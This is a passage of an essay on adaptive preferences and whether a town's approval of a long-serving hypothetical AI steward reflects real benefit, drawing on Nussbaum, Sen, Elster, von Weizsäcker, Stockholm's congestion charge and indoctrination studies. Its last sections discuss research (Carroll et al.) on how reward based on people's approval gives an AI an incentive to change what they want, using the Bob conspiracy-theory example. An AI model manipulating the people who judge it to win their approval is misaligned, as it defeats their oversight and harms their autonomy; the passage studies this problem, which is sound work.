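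Some of the town's voters may be in Vasanti's position. They might rank councils with punctual buses first, the steward's allocation with punctual buses second, and councils with late buses third. If they believe the buses will run late as soon as the councils return, they will vote for the allocation even though they would prefer councils with punctual buses. Someone could establish before the vote whether an elected council could keep the steward's timetable, but the steward knows the most about the buses.

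Baber's account is also a reason for caution about surveys. According to figures she cites, the share of Nigerian women who said it was all right for a husband to beat his wife fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013. Research in several African countries found that secondary schooling and household wealth most consistently predicted rejection of the practice. Baber suspects that many of the women who accepted it were reporting the local rules, because it had not occurred to them that the rules could be different. A 25-year-old who tells a pollster that the steward should allocate land may likewise only be describing how the town works.

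Baber's argument is less able to explain why voters turn down an option that is plainly available. Jayamma and Vasanti count as having wanted something better because they would take it, or did take it, once it became available. The councils are available on polling day and 80 people decline them, which seems to make these voters more like the Stockholm hostages. Baber could reply that some of them are still misinformed, or doubt that a restored council would have any power, much as she says American workers ask for coal mining jobs because they don't believe better jobs will arrive. This is plausible for some voters, but it depends on what they would choose with all the relevant information. Some of that information comes only from living under a council, and for someone who never has, there may be no definite fact about what she would choose.

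### Respect for the people being judged

An outside standard also lets some people tell others that they are wrong about their own lives. Terlazzo distinguishes two ways a state should respect its citizens, by letting them live by their own convictions and by treating them as authorities on their own good. Nussbaum's approach does well on the first because it offers opportunities without forcing anyone to use them. Terlazzo argues that it fails on the second, because a state that officially adopts a list of what makes a life fully human also declares that citizens who disagree have misunderstood their own lives. Giving each American state two senators does not imply this about citizens who disagree, because they can accept the rule as a way of living together without agreeing that it is true.

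Nussbaum later recast the list as a set of political principles that people with very different outlooks could share. Terlazzo thinks Nussbaum never brought her treatment of adaptive preferences into line with this change. Terlazzo extends the objection to the philosopher Serene Khader, who considers Nussbaum's way of drawing up the list elitist but keeps an objective account of human flourishing. Khader is also concerned about respect. She argues that people with adaptive preferences often exercise agency and moral reasoning, and she wants outsiders to treat a preference as suspect only provisionally and to learn more by talking with the people who hold it.

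Terlazzo accepts that the insult is smaller when a preference is not among someone's deepest convictions. This probably applies to many of the town's 80, who like the buses and have no particular theory of government. It would not apply to a man who was raised to see party politics as a vulgar form of conflict and still sees it that way after thinking hard about it. Khader's approach at least requires somebody to hear the man's reasons before setting his vote aside.

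Elizabeth Barnes raised a related problem about disability in 2009. Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and others often explain this away as adaptation. That explanation works only if we already assume that disability is bad for a person, which is what the disabled people dispute. The same could happen to the later society. People who have always had elections may find it hard to believe that anyone could be content without them, and so attribute that contentment to adaptation with no other evidence that something has gone wrong.

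The capability approach has a partial reply. Nussbaum says that the lack of ramps and lifts is the main thing that stops a wheelchair user from getting around, and that every society builds for the limitations of its average member, for example by making stairs low enough for most people to climb. An assessor can therefore ask whether someone is able to get around without assuming that walking is better. Similarly, he could ask whether the townspeople have effective control over the decisions that govern their lives without assuming that this control has to come from a council. This helps him allow for different forms of control, but it doesn't help him assess a population that says it can do without control altogether.

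### What adaptation explains

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the standard examples of adaptive preference are problematic, it cannot be because they are adaptive. Nussbaum's example of the child who gives up on flying supports his argument. The child has adapted as thoroughly as the village women, and the cases differ because Nussbaum's list includes clean water but not flying. By that list, the lack of clean water would seem just as wrong if the women had been furious about it.

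Adaptation explains why the town's contentment is weak evidence that the steward's allocation is good, but it isn't evidence that the allocation is bad. Noticing that a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees gives no reason to conclude that the room is freezing. To show that the allocation is bad, a critic needs either evidence about its effects or a standard like Nussbaum's and an argument for it.

### Three verdicts on the town's vote

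None of the three theorists wrote about AI stewards, so what they would make of the vote is partly guesswork. Elster would sort the 80 votes by how the voters came to want the allocation. He would accept the votes of people who had tried both systems and learned from the comparison, and distrust the votes of people who gave up on the councils because the councils seemed gone for good. If the allocation still won without the votes he distrusted, his account of sour grapes would give him no further objection, even if the allocation had reduced some people's capabilities.

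Sen would probably set the town's contentment aside and compare what people could do under the steward with what they could do under the councils. The cheaper housing and reliable buses would count for a lot, and so would the loss of a say. He leaves weighing such gains and losses to public reasoning, so he would presumably want a serious debate before the vote, with evidence from towns that had kept their councils, and could then accept either result.

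For Nussbaum, 80 votes cannot settle whether the residents are entitled to political control. Her verdict depends on what they voted for. If the town can reopen the question every four years and people are able to do so, they have kept the capability and chosen to leave the allocation to a machine, much as the Amish leave politics to others. If the vote is final, the 80 have taken political control from the other 20 and from every child in town, each of whom is owed it. She approves of an Indian Supreme Court doctrine that protects the constitution's essential features even from amendment. She has in mind the Emergency of the 1970s, when Indira Gandhi's large parliamentary majority easily passed amendments that removed civil liberties.

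Elster, Sen and Nussbaum can reach very different verdicts on the same vote. A 60-year-old who once sat on a council might compare the two systems carefully and prefer the steward. Elster would take her vote at face value, and Sen would treat it as a considered judgement that others could examine. Nussbaum would respect her wish to stay at home on council nights but would not count her vote towards abolishing the councils for good. A young man might want the councils mainly because the steward closed them. Elster would distrust his vote as counteradaptive, while Nussbaum would hold that he is entitled to a say in how the town is run, whatever his motive for wanting one.

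### Healthy, rich and without political control

A harder case is a steward that governs extremely well. After thirty years people live longer, know more, have more money and leisure, and are safe on the streets at night, but they have no influence over how the steward governs. Most of Nussbaum's capabilities have risen, but the political half of one, control over one's environment, has fallen.

Suppose an assessor scores each of the ten central capabilities from 0 to 10, treats political control as the tenth, and sets the minimum for each at 4. If the earlier society scored 5 on everything, its total was 50. The later society scores 8 on nine capabilities and 1 on political control, for a total of 73. Anyone who adds up the scores will prefer the later society. Nussbaum would not add them up, because she treats the central capabilities as limits on the pursuit of overall well-being. Her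 standard requires a society to reach the minimum on every capability, and only the earlier one does.

Her standard is less helpful if the earlier society had problems of its own. Suppose it scored 3 on bodily health, 3 on thought and education, and 5 on the rest. It then fell short on two capabilities, and the later society falls short on one. Both are unjust, and the list does not rank them. Baber similarly objects that the list provides no guidance when scarcity or conflict makes it impossible to secure everything on it for everyone. A parent whose child would have died under the old health service may reasonably think that the comparison between the two societies is the only one that matters.

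Nussbaum accepts that emergencies may justify suspending some entitlements, although she adds that politicians have done much to discredit the idea. This might excuse a temporary mandate that began in a real emergency, but it would not excuse keeping the steward on the same terms afterwards because people had become comfortable with it, even if they were happier with it than the society that installed it had ever been.

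She might also argue that more than one capability has fallen. The ten capabilities support one another, and several of the others have political parts, including free political speech and freedom of assembly. People who can talk about politics but never affect it may stop trying to work out what they think. Elster would again look at how the residents came to want this life, and would treat their health and wealth mainly as possible causes of their wants. Sen gives liberty considerable priority, so he would not let the gains in health simply outweigh the loss of liberty, but he has not said how large a gain would be enough.

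Breakey suggests a kind of evidence that could bear on whether political control belongs on such a list. He points out that people adapt to many grim circumstances and remain fairly happy, but that widespread powerlessness tends to produce learned helplessness, in which they become passive and resigned without becoming content. The limits of adaptation might then help to show what people need as opposed to merely want. If the residents of the rich town were listless and fatalistic, this would be a sign that the steward had taken away something they needed, whereas if they were cheerful and busy, it would count somewhat against Nussbaum. But the powerlessness Breakey describes is that of people who can't improve their situation by anything they do, and a steward could give people great control over their work, homes and families while giving them none over the government. Their good spirits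 would then show that people can live happily without a vote, which Nussbaum could accept and still keep the vote on her list.

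## How people come to prefer the arrangements they live under

People often keep an arrangement they would not have chosen, even when they can see the alternatives. Sour grapes alone can't explain this, because the town's wish for its councils should then revive once the ballot offered them again. People also get used to an arrangement and dislike giving it up. Some come to depend on it for their income or plans, and others grow up under it and know nothing else. A steward could cause all of this just by governing for thirty years, without trying to influence anyone.

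### A weight for habit

The economist von Weizsäcker (2012), in *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour*, calls preferences adaptive when people value their present situation more highly, relative to the alternatives, than they would if they were in a different one. This definition covers far more than the fox's case because it doesn't require frustration or self-deception. His main example is the endowment effect, a well-established finding in experimental economics. A teacher gives coffee mugs to 50 students in a class of 100, then asks the owners how much they would sell for and the others how much they would pay. On average, the owners ask for substantially more than the others offer, even though the mugs were handed out at random.

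A small model shows how habit can affect a decision to reverse the steward's changes. Suppose that a townswoman would value the councils at 10 and the steward's allocation at 7 if she were used to neither. Living under an arrangement adds a habit weight, h, to its value, and for her h is 4. After thirty years of the allocation, she compares 7 + 4 = 11 with 10 and sincerely votes to keep it. If the town had never lost its councils, she would compare 10 + 4 = 14 with 7 and vote just as sincerely to keep those. Whenever the gap between the two values is smaller than h, a town of people like her will endorse whichever arrangement it already has.

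Her vote to keep the allocation still shows that the councils are not better by more than 4 points. This would be quite a strong result if h were 1 and almost worthless if h were 20. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) compares such preferences to a measuring rod whose length depends on the table it is meant to measure. He adds that the rod might still be useful to someone who knew how its length changed, which for the town would mean estimating h.

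Voters differ in which arrangement they think is better, and by how much. If h is 4 for everyone, people who think the councils are better by more than 4 points want the councils whichever arrangement they live under, and people who think the allocation is better by more than 4 points always want the allocation. Everyone in between prefers the arrangement they have. If 65 of 100 adults wanted the councils before they got used to the allocation, only 20 want them afterwards, and nothing but habit has changed, then 45 people are in this middle group. We can therefore use the size of a swing in opinion to estimate how many people would have endorsed either arrangement, if we can rule out other causes.

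The model doesn't show whether the extra 4 points are a mistake. Von Weizsäcker points out that people strongly prefer to use their mother tongue, and nobody would call this a mistake. A shopkeeper who has spent years learning how to apply to the steward for land is better served by the allocation than a newcomer would be. But part of h could also be plain reluctance to change, which might disappear a month after the switch, and the vote would look the same in either case.

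Von Weizsäcker thinks that preferring what one has is mostly healthy. He imagines a man with the opposite tendency, who sells his piano for €500, values it at €700 as soon as it is gone, and buys it back. Each deal looked like an improvement when he made it, but he ends up with the same piano and €200 less. Von Weizsäcker proves, within his modelling framework, that preferences are adaptive if and only if nobody can go round in a circle like this. He uses the result to compare arrangements when preferences keep changing. In a wider sense, B is better than A if people could get from A to B by a series of steps, each of which they welcome at the time.

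Suppose the town restores the councils in two steps, starting with an elected council that controls half of the budget. This halfway arrangement is worth 8.5. The townswoman gains 1.5 and, because so much stays familiar, loses only 1 point of habit, so she votes in favour. Once she is used to it, she accepts the full councils by the same calculation. From there, she would not take one step back towards the allocation. By von Weizsäcker's standard the councils are therefore better, although she would reject them if the whole change were put to a single vote. This result depends on small changes disrupting habit much less than large ones. If she lost 2 points of habit at each step instead of 1, she would reject the first step.

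Von Weizsäcker doubts that people often find such paths. They look for improvements close to what they already have and stop when they see none, a habit he calls psychic provincialism. His example is health care, which Britain finances from general government revenue, Germany from a special tax on wages, and Switzerland from insurance premiums with subsidies for the poor. He says, without giving poll figures, that people in all three countries complain about their own system but would reject the other two by very large majorities. A gradual path between the systems might exist, but it would probably cost more at first, and politicians want health reforms to save money.

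Von Weizsäcker also proposes testing whether people who approve of a public project with the preferences they have beforehand would still approve of it with the preferences they have afterwards. The steward's allocation fails at the start, because the townswoman would have rejected it by 14 to 7, and it passes only in retrospect, by 11 to 10. Von Weizsäcker knows that many projects are like this, and he even praises entrepreneurs who launch products that most people would have voted against and who win them over later. But customers can choose not to buy a new product, whereas the steward's allocation applies to everyone in town. And in this example the town ends up approving of the worse arrangement, so its later approval can't show that the steward was right to overrule it.

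Even a good society would rely on habit. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, von Weizsäcker (2014) argues that institutions need adaptive preferences to be stable and legitimate. If h were zero, the town might replace its government after any year of poor bus service.

### Stockholm's congestion charge

People in Stockholm opposed a congestion charge, lived with it, and then voted on whether to keep it. From January 2006, drivers had to pay to cross a ring around the city centre on weekdays. Each crossing cost €1 to €2 depending on the time of day, according to *The Stockholm congestion charges*, a review by Börjesson and colleagues (2012).

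Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, describes how Stockholm came to try a congestion charge. The city's Social Democratic mayor had publicly promised that there would be no charge, but after the 2002 election the Green party demanded a full-scale trial in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government. Opponents called for a referendum, confident they would win. It was held in September 2006, after the trial had ended and the city had switched the charge off. During the trial, traffic across the toll ring had fallen by about 22 per cent, and congestion by 30 to 50 per cent.

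Eliasson compares six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge. The figures below exclude "don't know" answers, and the referendum result counts only valid votes.

| Date | State of the charge | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Planned | 43% |
| 2005 | About to start | 34% |
| April 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| September 2006 (referendum) | Switched off | 53% |
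| December 2007 | In force again | 65% |
| 2010 | In force | 67% |
| 2011 | In force | 68% |

Support rose by 19 percentage points from its low in 2005, during a furious argument about the broken promise, but by only 10 from 2004. The surveys up to 2006 covered the whole county, while those of 2007 and 2010 covered only the city, where support was about 3 points higher. Even so, two-thirds of people ended up supporting a charge that two-thirds had opposed, and no political party wanted to abolish it.

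Later surveys led Eliasson to doubt that visible gains in travel time were the main cause of the change of opinion on the Stockholm congestion charge, though *The Stockholm congestion charging trial 2006* (Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues, 2009) had called them pivotal. People's beliefs about the charge's effects became only slightly more favourable in 2006, and by 2010 and 2011 they had fallen back to about the level of 2004, while support stayed high. Support also rose within every group, whatever its members believed about its effects. It went from a low of 35 per cent to a peak of 77 among people who thought the charge had "some benefits", and more than tripled among people who thought it had no effect at all.

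Self-interest doesn't explain these changes in support any better. People who often paid the charge were always the least supportive of it, but their support also rose, from 15 to 53 per cent. Before the trial, support fell most steeply among people who did not expect to pay.

That leaves several explanations that are harder to separate. People may have feared crowded trains and technical failures that never came, though Eliasson thinks this could explain only part of the broad and lasting change. They may have been averse to losses, like the students with mugs. Before the trial, a driver weighed a certain payment against time she might save, and afterwards she weighed saving that money against losing the extra time she had come to enjoy.

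Eliasson favours an explanation from social psychology. Most people have no firm views about road pricing, so they borrow an attitude from an issue that seems similar, such as taxation or the environment. During the dispute the charge became a moral question about cars, freedom and broken promises. Later the vote gave it democratic legitimacy, and the new centre-right government, which had opposed it, earmarked the revenue for a motorway. People then began to judge the charge as a technical measure, and few felt strongly about it.

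The referendum also doesn't fit the simplest version of the status quo explanation. By September the charge had been off for several weeks, so the status quo was a city without one. Yet support was the same as in April. Either habits outlast an arrangement by at least some weeks, or something else was sustaining support.

Hess and Börjesson (2017), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, give stronger evidence of status quo bias. They surveyed people once in Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon, and twice in Gothenburg, which introduced a congestion charge in January 2013. The Gothenburg surveys, in November 2012 and November 2013, used separate samples of about 1,500 people. Excluding the undecided, support rose from 33 to 50 per cent. Hess and Börjesson also asked about deeper attitudes to the environment, taxes, equality and the use of prices to ration scarce goods. These attitudes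 barely changed in Gothenburg, and they influenced support for charging in much the same way in all four cities. Since neither these attitudes nor self-interest could explain the rise, Hess and Börjesson conclude that people tend to accept whatever is in place.

A policy brief by Mistra Urban Futures, *Lessons learned from the implementation in Gothenburg* (2017), supports the same conclusion. Attitudes improved both among people who changed how they travelled and among those who simply paid the charge. But "status quo acceptance" is partly a label for what other explanations don't account for, and it could include factors the surveys did not measure.

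New information is one possible explanation, and it seems to have mattered in New York, which introduced a congestion charge in January 2025. For *Essays in the Economics of Transportation*, Yang (2025) surveyed a panel of people before and after the charge began. Within a month, support rose only from 38 to 41 per cent, but opposition fell by 8 points, so many former opponents must have become neutral. The share who could name the correct toll rose from 35 to 53 per cent. Yang also showed a randomly chosen group that the charge had shortened driving times, which raised support among the group's initial opponents by 9 points. People whose own commutes had become faster noticed the change but were no more likely than others to become supporters.

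Yang's experiment is good evidence that learning can change minds about a charge. It doesn't show that learning explains Stockholm, where support kept rising while belief in the benefits didn't. Habit may also take more than a month to form. I think both learning and habit were at work, in shares that differ from city to city, which makes it hard to judge the steward's merits from a vote. In the model, learning raises the value of the allocation itself, perhaps from 7 to 9, while habit adds 4 whether or not the allocation is good.

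Asking voters which of the two happened to them might not help. In 2006, 29 per cent of Stockholm respondents were yes-voters who said that they had become more positive that year. When a survey in 2007 asked about the same year, only 13 per cent said so, although the share intending to vote yes had risen by 19 points. Eliasson concludes that people did not notice more than half of the change in their own attitudes. They also missed about three-quarters of the fall in their car trips. Similarly, a townsman who says in the thirtieth year that he never cared for the councils may have signed a petition for them in the second, and the petition would be the only evidence that his view had changed.

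The vote also suggests that people can approve of an arrangement without being grateful to whoever imposed it. *Access Magazine* notes that the parties opposed to the charge won the general election held at the same time. A town might likewise keep the steward's allocation and still be glad when the steward leaves.

The timing of the vote may have mattered as much as the trial itself. Edinburgh voted before any charge had begun, and Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging* reports that a clear majority rejected the plan. The two cities differ in many ways, but the model predicts this pattern even if their residents had identical tastes. Eliasson worries that politicians might conclude that they can introduce unpopular policies because voters will come round later. He asks what would then remain of the idea that people are usually the best judges of their own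 interests. The question is more pressing for a steward, which would have thirty years to wait for people to come round, compared with the seven months of Stockholm's trial.

### Groups that depend on a policy

Twenty months of living with a congestion charge did not win over most voters in Gothenburg, and 57 per cent rejected it in a consultative referendum in September 2014. The city kept it anyway. Transport & Environment, a campaign group, reports that the council wanted to protect funding for a new rail tunnel under the centre. The leading parties all wanted the tunnel and had become convinced that only the surplus from the charge could pay for it.

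Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the ways a policy changes the politics that later determine its future. When a policy gives people money, jobs or rights, they make plans around them, and then have a reason to defend the policy that they did not have when it began. The Social Security contributors whom Levinson and Sachs discuss are an example.

Stockholm's charge shows how this can win over even a policy's opponents. According to Eliasson, regional and national politicians agreed on a ten-year infrastructure package worth around €10 billion, funded partly by the charge and partly by the national government. Regional politicians had feared losing the revenue to the national budget, but the charge became very attractive to them once it brought in extra national money. Eliasson suspects that their change of mind then influenced voters, because people's views on the charge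 closely follow those of the party they support.

In the town, dependence could grow out of ordinary decisions. The steward grants long leases on land, and families build houses on them. Young people train for jobs in its planning office. A nursery opens because the steward's budget guarantees its rent for fifteen years. Suppose that 55 of the 100 voters would choose the councils if they had no personal stake, but 12 of them hold leases that a restored council could reopen. If all 12 vote to protect their leases, the allocation wins by 57 votes to 43. Nobody has deceived the leaseholders, and they may still think councils are the better way to run a town.

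Dependence is therefore close to the border between soft and hard entrenchment. Gothenburg's tunnel is on the hard side, since a majority of voters wanted the charge gone and the council kept it because losing it would have been expensive. The town's leaseholders are free to restore the councils and don't want to, which looks like the soft form, but their reason is that they would lose something by it. One way to tell the difference is to ask what would happen if they had nothing to lose. If the town guaranteed every existing lease under the councils, the 12 would go back to voting for them. A voter who has grown used to the allocation would not change her vote, because she wasn't voting to protect a lease.

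Guarantees become harder to give as more people depend on the steward's decisions. Over thirty years, nearly every household would have come to rely on some of those decisions, and a council that had to honour every decision people relied on would have little left to decide.

### Voters who grew up under the steward

Habit and dependence change what existing voters want, but a long mandate also changes who the voters are. Suppose voters are spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 80. After a 30-year term, those under 48, who make up 48 per cent of voters, have come of age under the steward. Those aged 36 or younger, 29 per cent of voters, have also had all their schooling under it, because they were six or younger when the term began. Only those aged 58 or older, 35 per cent of voters, spent at least ten years of adult life under the councils.

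For a term of T years, up to 62, the share of voters who came of age under the steward is T/62. For terms longer than 12 years, the share who had all their schooling under it is (T − 12)/62. The first share passes one half after 31 years and the second after 43. Real populations are not spread evenly across ages, and a town with many young adults would reach these points sooner.

The arrival of new voters can explain only part of the town's vote, in which 80 of 100 adults kept the allocation. If all 48 younger voters were among the 80, the other 32 came from the 52 older voters. If 65 per cent of the older voters wanted the councils at the start, as in the town as a whole, then 34 did and 18 did not. So even if all 18 still opposed the councils, at least 14 of the 34 must have changed their minds. Without those changes of mind, the allocation would have had at most 66 votes, so habit, dependence,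 learning or something else must account for at least 14.

The 48 younger voters would also probably not all agree. How far they would lean towards the allocation depends on how strongly growing up under one regime shapes people's political views and how long the effect lasts.

### What regimes and schools leave behind

The division of Germany provides unusually good evidence on this, because the border of 1945 did not result from a difference in what people wanted. Until 1990, East Germans lived under a communist government that intervened heavily in the economy and redistributed a great deal, while West Germans lived in a market economy. Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, compared the two populations after reunification. East Germans were more in favour of redistribution and state intervention, even after allowing for differences in how much people stood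 to gain from it. The difference was largest among older people, who had spent more years under communism. East German views were moving towards West German ones, and Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln calculated that full convergence would take one to two generations.

A follow-up, *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023), suggests that this may have been optimistic. It finds that East Germans still favoured redistribution more than West Germans did 27 years after reunification, and that convergence had slowed considerably. It also finds signs of the difference among people born after reunification, who presumably learned their views from their parents.

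The effect was larger among older people, who had spent the most years under communism as adults. If early schooling mattered most, we would expect the largest effect in the generation that grew up entirely under communism. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* reports that Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln think the effect could come from indoctrination, such as teaching the virtues of communism in schools, or simply from getting used to a large and intrusive public sector. A steward that never taught anyone to admire it could still change people's preferences in the second way.

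People can keep favoring redistribution without being loyal to the regime they learned it under. East Germans brought down their government through mass protests in 1989 but kept their taste for redistribution. People who grew up under a steward might similarly absorb some of its priorities, such as punctual buses and cheap housing, and still decide that elected councils should pursue them.

The East German evidence can't separate the effect of schools from that of everything else in a communist country, but a reform of Chinese textbooks comes closer to doing so. China introduced a new curriculum one province at a time between 2004 and 2010, and the government stated in official documents what it wanted students to believe. *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used the staggered timing to measure the curriculum's effect. Suppose only one of two provinces changes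 its textbooks in a given year. The researcher compares students in that province who are just too old for the new books with those just young enough, then compares the same age groups in the other province. Any difference between the age groups that appears in both provinces must have some other cause, such as national news, so the researcher subtracts it to get the effect of the curriculum.

Cantoni and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University and found that the reform had often achieved its aims. According to the economist Chris Blattman's summary of the working paper, students who had used the new curriculum held different views about political participation and democracy in China, trusted government officials more and were more sceptical of free markets. Evidence that they also behaved differently was mixed. The study's design is strong, but the students were a highly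 selected group surveyed only a few years after leaving school, and some may still have been repeating what they had learned to say from the textbooks. The study shows that changing textbooks alone can change opinions, but not how many of those opinions would last to the age of 40.

The most striking evidence of persistence comes from Germans who grew up under the Nazis. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) found that they were still much more anti-Semitic than Germans born before or after them. Voth (2015) explains in a blog post about the paper that the data came from representative surveys in 1996 and 2006, so the effect had outlived the regime by more than fifty years. Age alone doesn't explain the difference, because the oldest Germans were less anti-Semitic than those born in the 1920s and 1930s.

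The regime had used schools, the Hitler Youth, radio, print and film, and Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schooling was probably more effective than radio or cinema. Anti-Jewish attitudes increased most among people born in districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914, so Voigtländer and Voth infer that indoctrination worked best where it could build on existing prejudice. A steward's schools might also have most effect where their lessons matched what many parents already felt. In the town, this could be the old complaint that council meetings were tedious and favoured the chairman's friends.

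The Nazi and Chinese governments both meant to change what young people believed, and the Nazis pursued a single hatred with extraordinary intensity. A steward's schools, by contrast, might simply leave the councils out of the syllabus because there were none to teach about. The studies don't measure the effect of such an omission. I expect it to change people's opinions less than a deliberate campaign would, but it could have a greater effect on what they know, since a pupil can at least dispute a textbook that attacks the councils.

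Suppose that schooling alone had to reduce the number of the town's council supporters from 65 to 50. Only 29 per cent of voters had all their schooling under the steward, so support for the councils within this group would have to fall by about 52 points (15 divided by 0.29), from 65 per cent to 13. Habit acts on voters of every age, so it would need to move each age group by only 15 points, which is less than the swing in Stockholm between 2005 and April 2006. Over a 30-year term, then, habit seems to influence the vote more than schooling does, though schooling would matter more with every decade added to the mandate.

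Parents also shape their children's views, and may teach them the opposite of what schools do. Germans born after reunification went to school in a market economy and still inherited some of their East German parents' views. Parents in the town could likewise pass on a belief in elected councils that the steward's schools never mentioned, if they still missed the councils themselves.

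## How a final vote rewards a steward for changing the voters

A steward that governs a town for thirty years changes the people who live there, even if it has no stake in what they think of it. A vote on its work can give it that stake. Suppose the designers want a steward that serves the town well, so they train it to do whatever earns the town's approval at the end of the term. It can earn more approval by governing better or by changing the people who will vote, and its training gives it no reason to prefer governing better.

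Much therefore depends on exactly what the designers reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) uses a mathematical model to make this question precise. Its examples involve one AI system and one person, so applying them to a steward and a town takes some guesswork.

### A person whose judgements can change

AI researchers usually describe a decision-maker's problem as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the ways the world can be) and a set of actions. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state after the AI acts, and a reward function scores each step. The AI looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score over H steps, where H is called the horizon. The reward function is supposed to represent what somebody wants, and it stays the same, so what this person wants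 never changes.

Carroll and colleagues add a second variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates an action. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same step can score 10 under one θ and −100 under another. The transition rule now gives the probabilities of the next state and the next θ, and both depend on what the AI does. They call this model a dynamic-reward Markov decision process.

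In the town, the state would include the roads, the budget and whether the councils still meet, and θ would be how residents judge all this. Treating a whole town as one θ is a simplification. Carroll and colleagues think the model could be adapted to a group's combined preferences, but they leave this for later work. The model also doesn't separate wants from beliefs. A man who wrongly thinks the councils took bribes and a neighbour who has stopped caring about the councils could have the same θ if they score everything alike. The model can therefore show when changing a voter would increase the steward's reward, but not whether the voter has learned something or has only stopped wanting what she couldn't have.

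A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every θ that the person could come to have. The situation of the townswoman who values the councils at 10 and the allocation at 7 is ambiguous because her habit weight of 4 makes her prefer whichever she is used to. If the weight were 2, it would not be ambiguous, because she would prefer the councils whether she was used to them (12 to 7) or to the allocation (10 to 9).

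Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference between how θ develops under the AI's policy and how it would have developed if the AI had always done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the person. In the steward's case, the baseline is the values people would have come to hold without it. These may differ from the values they held when it took office, because opinions about councils would have changed over thirty years anyway.

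Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define in practice. For a steward, "doing nothing" could mean that it never took office and the councils carried on, or that it took office and sat idle, with nobody allocating land. The first is more useful for judging a mandate, but nobody can observe it directly.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example is a man called Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first Bob doesn't want to see them, and he scores being shown one at −100 and being left alone at 10. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores seeing another at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the AI then leaves him alone for a step, he goes back to his original outlook.

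Suppose the AI's objective is to maximise the sum of Bob's scores, where Bob scores each step as he is at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward. If the AI shows him a conspiracy theory at each of H steps, the first scores −100 and each of the remaining H − 1 scores 100, for a total of 100(H − 2). Leaving him alone throughout gives a total of 10H. Over two steps, leaving him alone has the higher total, 20 to 0. The conspiracy theories have the higher total over three steps, 100 to 30, and over thirty steps, 2,800 to 300.

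Final reward gives the AI a stronger incentive to change Bob than real-time reward does, because Bob as he is at the end scores every step, including the first. The original Bob would give that step −100 points, and real-time reward would count his objection. Under final reward, the conspiracy theorist he has become gives it 100 instead. So even if there is only one step, the AI scores 100 by changing Bob and 10 by not changing him.

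If the steward's score depends on yearly approval, residents who object when the town's councils are closed in the second year affect that score. If the score depends entirely on a vote in the thirtieth year, their objections matter only if they still hold them then or have passed them on to another voter.

Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers that produce this result, but they argue that more extreme scores would not settle the matter. If Bob hates the thought of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he might want to score the first step at −10,000, or whatever it takes to stop the AI. But the other Bob could do the same, and each would keep making his scores more extreme to override the other's. The drafters of a mandate could likewise set a huge penalty for changing people's minds about the councils, but residents who had changed their minds might see it as a penalty on having come to their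 senses.

The same numbers can also describe a case where influence seems welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic, scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's. Yet many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and might want it to nudge Diana, and no formula that uses only these scores and transitions can give both answers. Whether a steward is more like Diana's trainer or Bob's AI system also can't be determined from the residents' scores alone.

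### How the length of a term matters

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about when real-time reward makes influence worthwhile. It covers simple cases in which the person has two possible ways of judging, every action has a definite result, and a particular action moves her irreversibly from the first way of judging to the second. If the AI could earn a higher average score per step from the changed person than it ever could while leaving her unchanged, and the horizon is long enough, then every policy that maximises real-time reward will change her. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he can go back, but the reasoning is similar.

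The proof works because the loss from changing someone is limited, while the gain keeps adding up. Suppose the steward's score is the sum of its yearly approval ratings. If it closes the councils, it loses 40 points once, through protests and lost goodwill, but from then on the changed town rates it 2 points a year higher than the unchanged town would have. Over a 10-year term, closing them lowers its score by 20 points overall, so it does better to leave them open. Over a 30-year term, it gains 20 points by closing them.

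A shorter mandate reduces the problem in two ways. Some kinds of influence, such as bringing up a generation that has never seen a council meeting, take longer than the term. Others are possible within the term, but it ends before they benefit the steward enough to justify the effort.

But a short horizon also leads the AI to ignore long-term harm. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which brings in clicks today but makes people trust the recommendations less afterwards. A system that plans only one step ahead has no reason to avoid it, and they note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. In the town, a steward that plans only for the next vote could promise low rents just before it and leave the shortfall for later. Bob's case also shows that if only the final verdict counts, planning one step ahead may be enough to give an AI a reason to change what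 people want.

Repeatedly renewing a short mandate may not keep the steward's planning short-term either. Carroll and colleagues show this for recommender systems that choose each item separately but score it by a long-term measure, such as how long the user will stay. If engineers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results of its own choices, and its predictions become accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans over the whole period. A steward with thirty one-year mandates, retrained every year to improve the town's predicted satisfaction over the following decade, might likewise end up acting like a long-term planner.

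### Eight objectives as rules for a mandate

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including real-time and final reward. The objectives differ in whose judgement determines the score for the AI's actions, and each roughly corresponds to rules that a society could write into a mandate.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Closest mandate rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward | The person at the end | One verdict when the mandate ends | Ignores earlier objections |
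| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Continuous approval, such as a monthly poll | Can reward making people easier to please |
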